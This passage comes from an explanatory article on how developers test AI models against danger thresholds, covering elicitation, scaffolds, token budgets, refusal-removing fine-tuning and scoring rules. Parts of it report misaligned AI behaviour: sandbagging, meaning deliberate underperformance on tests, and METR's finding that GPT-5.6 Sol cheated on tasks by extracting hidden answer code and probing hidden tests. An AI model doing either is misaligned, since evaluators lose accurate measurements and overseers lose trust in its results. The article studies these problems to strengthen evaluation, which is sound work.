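# Developer control over the tests behind findings that an AI model is below a danger threshold

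## What is a below-threshold finding, and who produces it?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies that build large AI models test new models before release for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or some other step. A below-threshold finding is a developer's conclusion, after testing a model, that the model has not reached such a level. Most people outside the company learn of the finding from a system card, the public document in which a developer presents its tests and its judgement of the risk.

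In a dangerous-capability test, the tester gives the model a task, lets it work, often with web search or other software, and grades the result. No company will test a model by having it help build a real weapon, so testers use proxy tasks, which are safe, testable tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. The grade depends on both the model and elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing time, repeated attempts or extra training. If testers draw less ability out of the model than a relevant user or attacker could, they have under-elicited it. Its score will then be too low, and no one can tell from the score alone by how much.

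Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1 and, as of November 2026, judges that none of its released models has reached CB-2.

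### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

A model that completes a task can do that task, unless the grading was wrong or the answers leaked into its training data. Failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools, stopped it too early or used a version that refuses such requests. The task may also have required something a real attacker would never need. So failure shows that the model lacks the dangerous ability only if any model with that ability would pass the task and the testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

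Chance makes this worse, because ten failures in ten independent attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as about 26%. At that rate, an attacker who could try twenty times would almost certainly succeed at least once. By contrast, a single genuine success is enough to show that the rate is above zero.

Easy tasks are good for ruling danger out, since a model that cannot answer basic virology questions is unlikely to guide anyone through a weapons project. Once models pass the easy tasks, a developer who still wants to say "below" has to argue from failures on hard ones, and those leave more explanations open. (Passing a hard proxy task doesn't prove the whole dangerous ability either, because a real attack has steps that no proxy covers.)

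One response is to apply safeguards unless the developer can rule out the danger. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out that the model gave would-be attackers the degree of help its policy guarded against, so it released the model under the stronger safeguards. Anthropic now also applies protections for CB-1, although it writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold. For CB-2, it makes the opposite decision, based on what the models fail to do.

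### One finding, step by step

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, briefly explains why Anthropic placed that model below CB-2. Its test results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it "did not improve on several of the weaknesses" that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The finding therefore depends mostly on the Mythos 5.1 card, published three weeks earlier, where the steps behind such a finding are easiest to follow. The steps are, in order, a threat scenario, a proxy task, a model version, elicitation, scoring, an alarm level and a judgement. The developer normally decides each step, though outsiders contribute tasks, expertise and grades.

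The threat scenario specifies who the attacker is and what the model would provide. Anthropic wrote the CB-2 scenario and can rewrite it. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among recent changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks. ConductAtlas, which tracks company terms, describes the change in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The older wording was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and the newer wording is about replacing world-leading specialists from end to end. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but if ConductAtlas' paraphrase is right, the newer wording looks harder to meet.

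Anthropic also used proxy tasks. For known weapons, these were two long virology planning tasks, a set of virology questions with images, and a test of designing DNA that evades the screening of gene-synthesis companies. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, contributed to all of them. For novel weapons, Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied two problems in predicting or designing biological sequences. One of these had also been attempted by 57 people from the top of the US labour market in machine-learning biology. Experts also tried to plan attacks with the model's help (red teaming). In a defensive exercise with Frontier Design Group, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to make a crop resistant to a hypothetical engineered pathogen. The card lists the purpose of each test and refers readers to earlier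 cards for details of the known-weapon tests. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence behind the Mythos 5.1 finding, notes that the finding depends on human-intensive exercises. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026.

Someone also has to choose which version of the model to test. A developer saves many checkpoints, or snapshots, during training, and the finished model usually refuses requests about weapons, so testers often use a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse. The Mythos 5.1 card gives two accounts of which version was tested, and they are hard to reconcile. Anthropic states in the summary of findings that it ran all the evaluations in the section on the final snapshot. It then writes in the account of the tests that refusals had lowered performance, so several scores from the red teaming, the trials with human users and the known-weapon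 tests came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, while the automated CB-2 tests ran on the final version. Anthropic calls the earlier snapshot representative. It may have been, but snapshots can differ in ability. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a description of an early version of the next model as "stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model".

Participants in the human-run tests generally had extended thinking (extra computation before the model answers), web search and research tools. Even the helpful-only model occasionally refused or underperformed on what Anthropic calls a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, though the company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Anthropic's own science fellows, who tried to design a novel agent, found that they had to use their subject knowledge to frame questions that drew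 out useful information. This partly supports the finding, since a user without such knowledge would get less, but it leaves open what a more practised user would have got.

Red-teaming scores depend on expert opinion. On Anthropic's published scale, an uplift score of 0 means nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median was 2. With so few raters and such varied scores, the choice of experts could plausibly change the result. Automated scores can also depend on the software used. When Anthropic updated the software for the virology questions, the ranking of two older models reversed. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored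 0.56 under the old version, compared with 0.55 and 0.59 under the new one. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful.

A developer then compares the score with an alarm level, the score at which it starts to treat the ability as notable. A careful developer sets this level below the real threshold to leave a safety margin for under-elicitation and later improvement. The known-weapon tests have explicit levels. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the planning tasks, where the level is 0.80, and 0.58 on the virology questions, where human experts averaged 0.221. But the definition of CB-2 includes no number. The closest equivalent in the red teaming is the top rating on the uplift scale, which no expert has yet given a model.

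The judgement is mostly qualitative. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because the model had weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and a tendency to make mistakes that only considerable expertise would catch. It holds this conclusion "with some uncertainty", and some of its own evidence weighs against it. In the crop exercise, graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists', and the best generalist team outscored a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with Frontier Design Group that generalists largely overcame the expertise gap in that scenario. But the exercise had only five teams working on a defensive problem, and specialists in plant disease are not the handful of people CB-2 is about, so the result is far from showing that the model had crossed the threshold. More awkwardly, Anthropic says that some of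 the weaknesses seen in red teaming may be more pronounced in the helpful-only variant. Part of the case for "below" could therefore come from the version tested, although Anthropic saw some of the same problems in Mythos 5.1 itself.

The newest card, for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, follows the same pattern. In passages quoted by thezvi, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi agrees that the model belongs below CB-2 but asks what higher number would have changed that conclusion.

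The same card shows how much the wording can matter at this last step. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below its threshold for automated AI research. One test for that threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and according to thezvi, Anthropic's estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in an update to its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. The policy applies where the company will "observe or expect" the acceleration, and Anthropic now expected it, though it had not claimed to have observed it. In thezvi's view, the measurements had already made "below" untenable.

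Outside organisations take part in these tests, but their role is limited. Anthropic writes in the Mythos 5.1 card that it ran most evaluations in-house. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names Frontier Design and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, as external evaluators. METR (2026) had access to the model over ten business days and used five tasks. Its agreement with Anthropic was unpaid and let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR examined the acceleration of AI research and notes that it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold.

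### What a regulator may hold

A regulator's view of a finding depends on what reaches it, and laws in California and the European Union now settle part of that. The DNA-screening test is a convenient example. In it a model designs DNA fragments that should assemble into a dangerous virus and pass the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on orders. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic's "low concern" level requires all ten on at least one method. Five levels of evidence would let a regulator check different things about that result:

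1. The conclusion alone: "the alarm level was not reached". A regulator can check that the developer made a determination, and for which model. It learns nothing about the strength of the test.
2. A summary with scores. One in ten against a required ten looks like a wide gap, and the regulator can compare it with earlier models. It cannot tell whether the nine misses come from the model or from the test.
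3. A full description of the method, with the tasks, model version, tools, number of attempts, computing time and grading rules. Now it can look for design flaws. Anthropic discloses one here: the automatic grader may exclude valid approaches and pass designs that would not work biologically. The regulator still has to trust that the test ran as described.
4. Raw results, meaning item-level scores, transcripts (the full record of each attempt) and evaluation logs (the machine record of the whole run, including its settings). A virologist could regrade the nine misses and separate refusals or broken tools from real inability. Nobody can read off from them what the model would have done under a different prompt.
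5. The model itself, preferably with a helpful-only version. The regulator can set its own tasks, give the model more time and see whether the failures persist. For this it needs skilled staff, computing power and secure premises, and its own elicitation may fall short too.

The Mythos 5.1 card gives more detail than a summary but less than a full method description. It includes scores, rubrics and alarm levels, and it reports the red teaming through ratings and summarised remarks.

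### What depends on the finding

Anthropic lists the protections it applies to models it treats as having reached CB-1: classifiers that screen exchanges in real time, controls on exemptions, a bug bounty, rapid responses to jailbreaks and security against theft of the model's weights. A model below a threshold usually gets lighter safeguards than one above it, and even a finding that one model is weaker than another can lead to lighter safeguards for the weaker one. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 received lighter biology classifiers than Fable 5. Anthropic explained that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks, though thezvi read its virology results as marginally better than those of Mythos 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Opus 5 now answers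 when Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request.

The link between finding and safeguard is looser for CB-2. Anthropic placed both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 below this threshold but still "opted" to apply the expanded biology safeguards it had introduced with the previous generation. Its policy would have called for stronger protection if it had found the models above CB-2. Below the threshold, the company has more room to decide how much to restrict and for whom. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in biomedical research to apply for Mythos, the version with more permissive biology safeguards.

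## How much does elicitation effort change what a test finds?

Testers can raise a model's score without changing the task, but the size of the increase varies widely. In some tests, a single change of settings has roughly tripled the score, while in others a well-funded effort barely changed it. So nobody can correct for weak elicitation by adding a standard amount to the result.

Often the simplest change is to reword the prompt (the text the model receives) or add a few solved examples to it. A scaffold, also called a harness, is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps, so it can run a command, read the output and choose its next move. The scaffold also controls what information the model keeps from earlier steps, which matters in long tasks because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

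Testers usually limit computing time by capping the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A run that hits the cap counts as a failure, even if the model was close to a solution. Testers also decide how many attempts to allow and whether one success is enough. They can use a helpful-only version of the model, which does not refuse requests. They can go further and fine-tune the model on examples from the dangerous field, or from a harmless field that needs the same skills.

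*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to put these methods on one scale. It measures each method by its "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the method. Most of the methods surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Asking a model to think step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks and needed no training, though each answer took about ten times as much computing power to produce. Methods that needed fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computing power of the original training for it.

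Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and have limited confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another. The models they discuss are old, and current ones do much of their step-by-step reasoning without being asked. But Davidson and colleagues are still right that many organisations can afford to improve an existing model, though few can afford to train a leading one.

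### The same model with different software

The clearest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test unrelated to weapons. It consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds. The model scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

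The "Standard" scaffold lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations (compaction). The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so they are not quite a like-for-like pair. Here are ARC Prize's results at matched settings:

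| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter scaffold scored 36 percentage points higher than the Standard scaffold at maximum effort and 80 points higher at low effort. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $17,000 compared with about $26,000 for the Standard run, so a large testing bill is poor evidence that elicitation was thorough.

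OpenAI had explained the mechanism two months earlier, for an older model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol goes from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The official scaffold had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI found this by examining the attempts, after being puzzled that a model with its record in mathematics should do so badly. (A low score on a public intelligence test gives a developer a strong reason to go looking for a fault in the test.)

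ARC Prize reasonably keeps the Standard scaffold so it can compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface. A threshold test, however, is meant to find out what somebody could get from the model, and OpenAI offers both of the missing settings to its customers.

Mixing scaffolds also makes comparisons between models unreliable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run on the Standard scaffold. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. Unreliable comparisons matter for thresholds too, because developers sometimes draw conclusions about one model from another, as Anthropic did about Opus 5.5 from Mythos 5.1.

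Testers of hacking ability learned a similar lesson earlier. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 high-school-level challenges in which the model has to break into a system or decode a file to find hidden text. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 tasks it was given, and took this as a sign of low ability. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, then solved 81 of 85 tasks with a fairly simple scaffold (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024).

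The usual summary, 29% against 95%, overstates the effect of elicitation because Palisade used OpenAI models, not Gemini, and the two teams left out different tasks. The difference in tasks also affects the comparison with EnIGMA, an earlier and more elaborate scaffold that solved 72 of the full 100 tasks. Palisade dropped 15 tasks, mostly because they needed internet resources that no longer existed. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, its score on Palisade's set would be 85%.

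Palisade's own results allow a fairer comparison. GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with the basic scaffold, ten steps and one attempt. It solved 79 with more tools, up to 30 steps, a planning stage, a prompt that made it reason before each action, and five attempts. Palisade reached 81 by having a stronger model, o1-preview, write the plan. No single change explains the improvement. When Turtayev and colleagues removed the features one at a time, the largest loss from any change to the scaffold was eight tasks, from dropping a feature that kept the model's commands in a valid format.

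Some of the answers may have leaked into the models' training data. When asked to submit flags without solving the tasks, Palisade's agent got nine right, though seven of those tasks looked easy enough to solve almost immediately. In another case it submitted the flag of a different task. But leaked answers would also have helped GPT-4o with the basic scaffold, so they probably don't explain most of the difference between 26 and 79.

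Results from Google's Project Zero show the effect of a scaffold separately from the effect of extra attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in a benchmark built by Meta. With Project Zero's scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

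### How long the model may work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has done the most systematic work on token limits. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular let models run far longer on hacking tasks than testers normally do. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher cap cost around $10 on average and always less than $60, which almost any attacker could afford. Testers have to spend more because they need many tasks and several runs of each.

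Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. The last few points are therefore expensive, and scores can keep rising at budgets well beyond what the tester can afford.

Token limits also change estimates of how long a task a model can manage. AISI measures this by the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the estimate for the best models on hacking tasks rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break through The Last Ones, one of AISI's practice networks, and no model AISI tested did so with fewer than 30 million tokens. A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and the longest hacking tasks are likely to matter most for a danger threshold.

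AISI still uses the low cap for some purposes. It explains that without the cap, models succeed so often on its short tasks that it cannot calculate a time horizon. It says that the cap and its simple scaffold artificially lower success rates but let it compare figures across models. This is a reasonable choice for tracking a trend, but it would be a problem if somebody used the 2-hour figure to argue that a model was below a threshold.

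How much extra tokens help depends on the benchmark. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five attempts per task under each condition. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, though they used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark that testers already run with generous budgets, going from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens also added 0.3 points. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

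AISI suspects that extra computing time helps where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If so, token limits may distort cyber findings more than biology findings, since a language model cannot try out a laboratory protocol. This is only a guess from neighbouring fields, because none of the seven benchmarks was about biological weapons.

Newer models make better use of long runs. McFadyen and colleagues found that later generations improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, often only at large budgets. A developer that keeps last year's budget cap so that scores stay comparable may therefore understate each new model's capabilities by more than it did the previous model's.

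### What repeated attempts can and cannot do

Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt at a task, it will succeed at least once in 10 attempts 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), and at least once in 50 attempts 99.5% of the time. A tester who runs only five attempts will see no successes 59% of the time.

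The formula applies to one task with a fixed success rate. It is easy to misuse with an average over many tasks, because repeated attempts mostly help with tasks the model can already solve sometimes. If a model succeeds 20% of the time on half of a benchmark's tasks and never on the other half, its average is 10%, but 50 attempts at every task will solve only about half of them. Real results look similar. In Palisade's basic set-up, GPT-4o solved about 30% of the tasks with one attempt and 50% with ten. If every task had carried the same 30% chance, ten attempts would have solved about 97%.

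The number of attempts a model needs can indicate which attacks are feasible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI was about to release for anyone to download. They fitted a curve to its results on professional-level hacking challenges and estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working in private, for example by searching open-source code for flaws. Against a live system, needing that many attempts would probably deter an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because hundreds of failures would risk detection.

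The attacker also has to recognise when an attempt has succeeded. In hacking this is often easy, since an exploit run against the attacker's own copy of a program either works or doesn't. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps by letting models submit answers repeatedly. In one condition they told the models whether each answer was correct, and in the other only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated submission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Even the 9.3 overstates the gain, because the scoring counted a run as correct if it contained a correct answer anywhere, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one.

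Someone planning a biological weapon is usually in the second position. They could ask for fifty protocols, but they would have to do the laboratory work to find out which one works, or already know enough to judge. Anthropic's experts reported that Mythos 5.1 made errors that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. This is a good but incomplete reason not to apply the 99.5% figure to biology, because a partly trained attacker can throw out the worst plans, and another model might help choose among the rest. McFadyen and colleagues mention a small pilot in which a model picking the best of several answers recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks.

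### Refusals, fine-tuning and hidden ability

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most ambitious published attempt by a developer to find the worst that others could do with its model. Anyone can download gpt-oss and retrain it, so OpenAI tried retraining it for harmful uses first. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then used OpenAI's own methods to train one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking.

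In biology, the effect was large on some tests. One required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The normal model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure what it knew. The retrained model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. But the model stayed below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

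The extra training did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking. The model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. After practice on 264 challenges, its score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. The team also tried training it on a stronger model's solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps, but none of these methods added more than four points. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Most of the failures were general mistakes, such as misjudging time limits or dropping a promising approach too early.

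OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High", OpenAI's capability threshold, in either field. The work supports a below-threshold finding much more strongly than a single run of the normal model would have. It also shows that more effort does not always uncover more danger. Still, OpenAI designed, ran and judged the study, and the researchers list several possible shortcomings: small training sets, simple scaffolds, and no attempt to restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

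Fine-tuning can also recover an ability that a model has but does not show. A model may underperform for ordinary reasons, such as a leftover aversion to harmful topics or a habit of imitating an average human answer. It may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that helpful-only training should remove a general aversion to harm, as long as the developer includes some dangerous tasks in that training. It offers less assurance about a model that holds back only on a few important tests, because the training may never affect that behaviour. When Redwood published the piece, it thought models were not yet capable of such targeted sandbagging.

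A tester who fails to find an ability in a model cannot normally know whether it was there, so researchers have built models whose abilities they already know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes training a model to copy a strong model's answers when the prompt contains a password and a weak model's answers otherwise. The default password was an innocent-looking instruction to read the problem carefully. The researchers put a wrong password in 80% of the weak examples so that the model learned to respond only to the right one. A tester can measure the full ability by using the password, then try prompts or fine-tuning without it to see how much of that ability comes back.

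Testing an elicitation method on a model whose abilities researchers have deliberately locked measures how well the method itself works, which ordinary capability tests cannot do. But a deliberate lock may be easier or harder to undo than whatever makes a model underperform naturally, so a method that succeeds on one may fail on the other.

Redwood Research gives several reasons why fine-tuning could fail to recover an ability. If human experts write the examples, training may teach the model to perform like those experts even where it could do better. The best strategy for a model may also be very different from a human's. In one set of AI research tasks, models checked their score about eight times as often as people did. Fine-tuning can also fail because data is limited. If there were ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, a model that held back on only one of the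 test tasks would never be trained on an example that corrected it. Training by trial and error doesn't need human examples, but it works only if somebody can grade the results well enough to notice when the model is holding back.

### When is the elicitation good enough?

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that no test can establish an upper limit on a model's ability, because a better scaffold or more training might always turn a failure into a success. Taken literally, this is right, but a misuse threshold only needs a limit on what attackers can get out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle establish this limit if they were better than attackers at eliciting the model's abilities, but doubt that current testers are.

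Redwood Research compares the labour and skill of a developer's testers with those of the people who might misuse a model. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might do so, and each contractor is probably more skilled. When outsiders publish a better scaffold, the team can adopt it too. The comparison looks much less favourable to the testers against a state or a well-funded laboratory, the kind of user CB-2 describes. The teams in Anthropic's crop exercise had 16 hours, while a weapons programme could spend months with the same model.

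Under EU rules, developers are now expected to match attackers when they test a model. To do so, they have to match the attackers' tools, tokens and number of attempts as well as their people. They also have to include fine-tuning if attackers can download or steal the model. Testers start with some advantages, such as access to helpful-only versions, but only while the developer keeps the model secure.

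Testers can also increase the effort until the score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as nearly flat when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. AISI is similarly trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. For example, in AISI's tests on simulated networks, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. A later version leveled off on The Last Ones, by which time it was completing most of the attack.

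A plateau in scores is evidence only about the kind of effort that the tester varied. HealthBench scores stayed flat as McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limit, but the average success rate rose from 50% to 78% when they split the same budget into ten separate attempts and counted the best one. A weak scaffold could also produce a false plateau. Testers therefore need to vary several kinds of effort. They also need to read some of the failed attempts, which is how OpenAI found the fault in its ARC-AGI-3 runs.

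The safety margin has to cover whatever uncertainty remains. Davidson and colleagues recommended such a margin in 2023, and later measurements show how wide it might have to be. The time horizon AISI measured grew about sevenfold from a larger token budget alone, and GPT-4o's score on InterCode-CTF tripled. A margin wide enough to cover changes of this size would put almost every recent model over the danger threshold, so a margin can make up for small gaps in elicitation but is a poor substitute for doing it well.

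The margin below a threshold can be narrower if the developer repeats its tests as methods improve and can still restrict the model afterwards. OpenAI can restrict Astra, which runs on servers it controls, but not copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded. Nobody can measure the margin if the threshold isn't numerical, as with CB-2.

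## How do the choice of tasks and the scoring rules decide the result?

Two testers can give the same model the same tools, token budget and number of attempts and still disagree about whether it is below a threshold, because they may have picked different tasks, compared the model with different people or set different rules for success. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the choice of one scoring rule could change the answer.

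Like AISI, METR measures time horizons by how long skilled people need for a task, but its main figure is for 50% success, not 80%. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people ten hours, though it usually finishes much sooner than they do. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task as set. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the model's horizon under three rules for scoring such attempts. The last column compares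 each result with an invented threshold of 40 hours.

| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | Against 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | below |
| discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | above |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | – | above |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. A developer with a 40-hour threshold could follow this respectable convention and report "below", even though the top of the interval reaches the threshold.

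None of these rules is obviously right for a danger threshold. Counting a shortcut as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the work, when it may have been able to. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. If models cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, discarding those attempts makes them look more capable than they are. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The right rule depends partly on the threshold. For example, breaking into a test environment is fairly good evidence that a model can hack, but poor evidence that it can do machine-learning research.

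A better remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions also affect how often models cheat, so the test itself may cause some of the cheating.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and had not reached "Critical", OpenAI's top threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This argument is reasonable but much less direct than a measurement, and the trend could not be used to detect a model that broke it.

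The result also depends on how the tester scores crashes and refusals. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, solves the task in 30, fails in 45, and crashes or refuses in the other 25. Its success rate is 30% if those 25 count as failures and 40% if the tester drops them. It could have been as high as 55% if all 25 had succeeded. To rule out danger, a tester needs to rerun the 25 or treat 55% as a possible success rate. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks, and several people review any run flagged for cheating before the score becomes final.

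### Which tasks

METR's tasks are poorly suited to testing a 40-hour threshold because none takes a person more than 30 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The figures of 71 and 270 hours are therefore extrapolated from a curve that METR fitted mostly to shorter tasks.

The mix of tasks affects the result even within the range the tasks cover. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimates changed even though the models had not. They rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. METR thinks the new tasks likely came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

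A handful of tasks can determine whether a model is found to be below a threshold. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) recalculated its results without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, whose answers a model might have seen in training. For most models the time horizon changed by 5 to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6 it dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this kind of optimisation problem. Including or excluding the public tasks is defensible, but if the threshold had been ten hours, Opus 4.6 would have been above it with them and below it without them.

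The differences between fields are even larger. One of the main researchers behind the time-horizon work writes in a January note on its limitations (METR, 2026) that horizons for visual computer use, where a model has to work from what is on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If that ratio held for a model with a ten-hour horizon in software, its horizon for visual computer use would be only 6 to 15 minutes. So a developer can't apply a horizon measured in one field to a threshold in another.

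The choice of tasks within one field can also overstate or understate the danger. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, while most real projects involve vague goals, earlier decisions and other people. A model that does well on tasks like these may do much worse on real projects, so such tasks tend to overstate the danger. A test that leaves out the kind of work a model does best will understate it.

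### Which people, and which average

METR's task times come from skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They start each task without background knowledge of the project. Someone who already knew the code would be faster, and so would an AI company's top engineers.

The curve METR fits to the results shows what a different comparison group would do:

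p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

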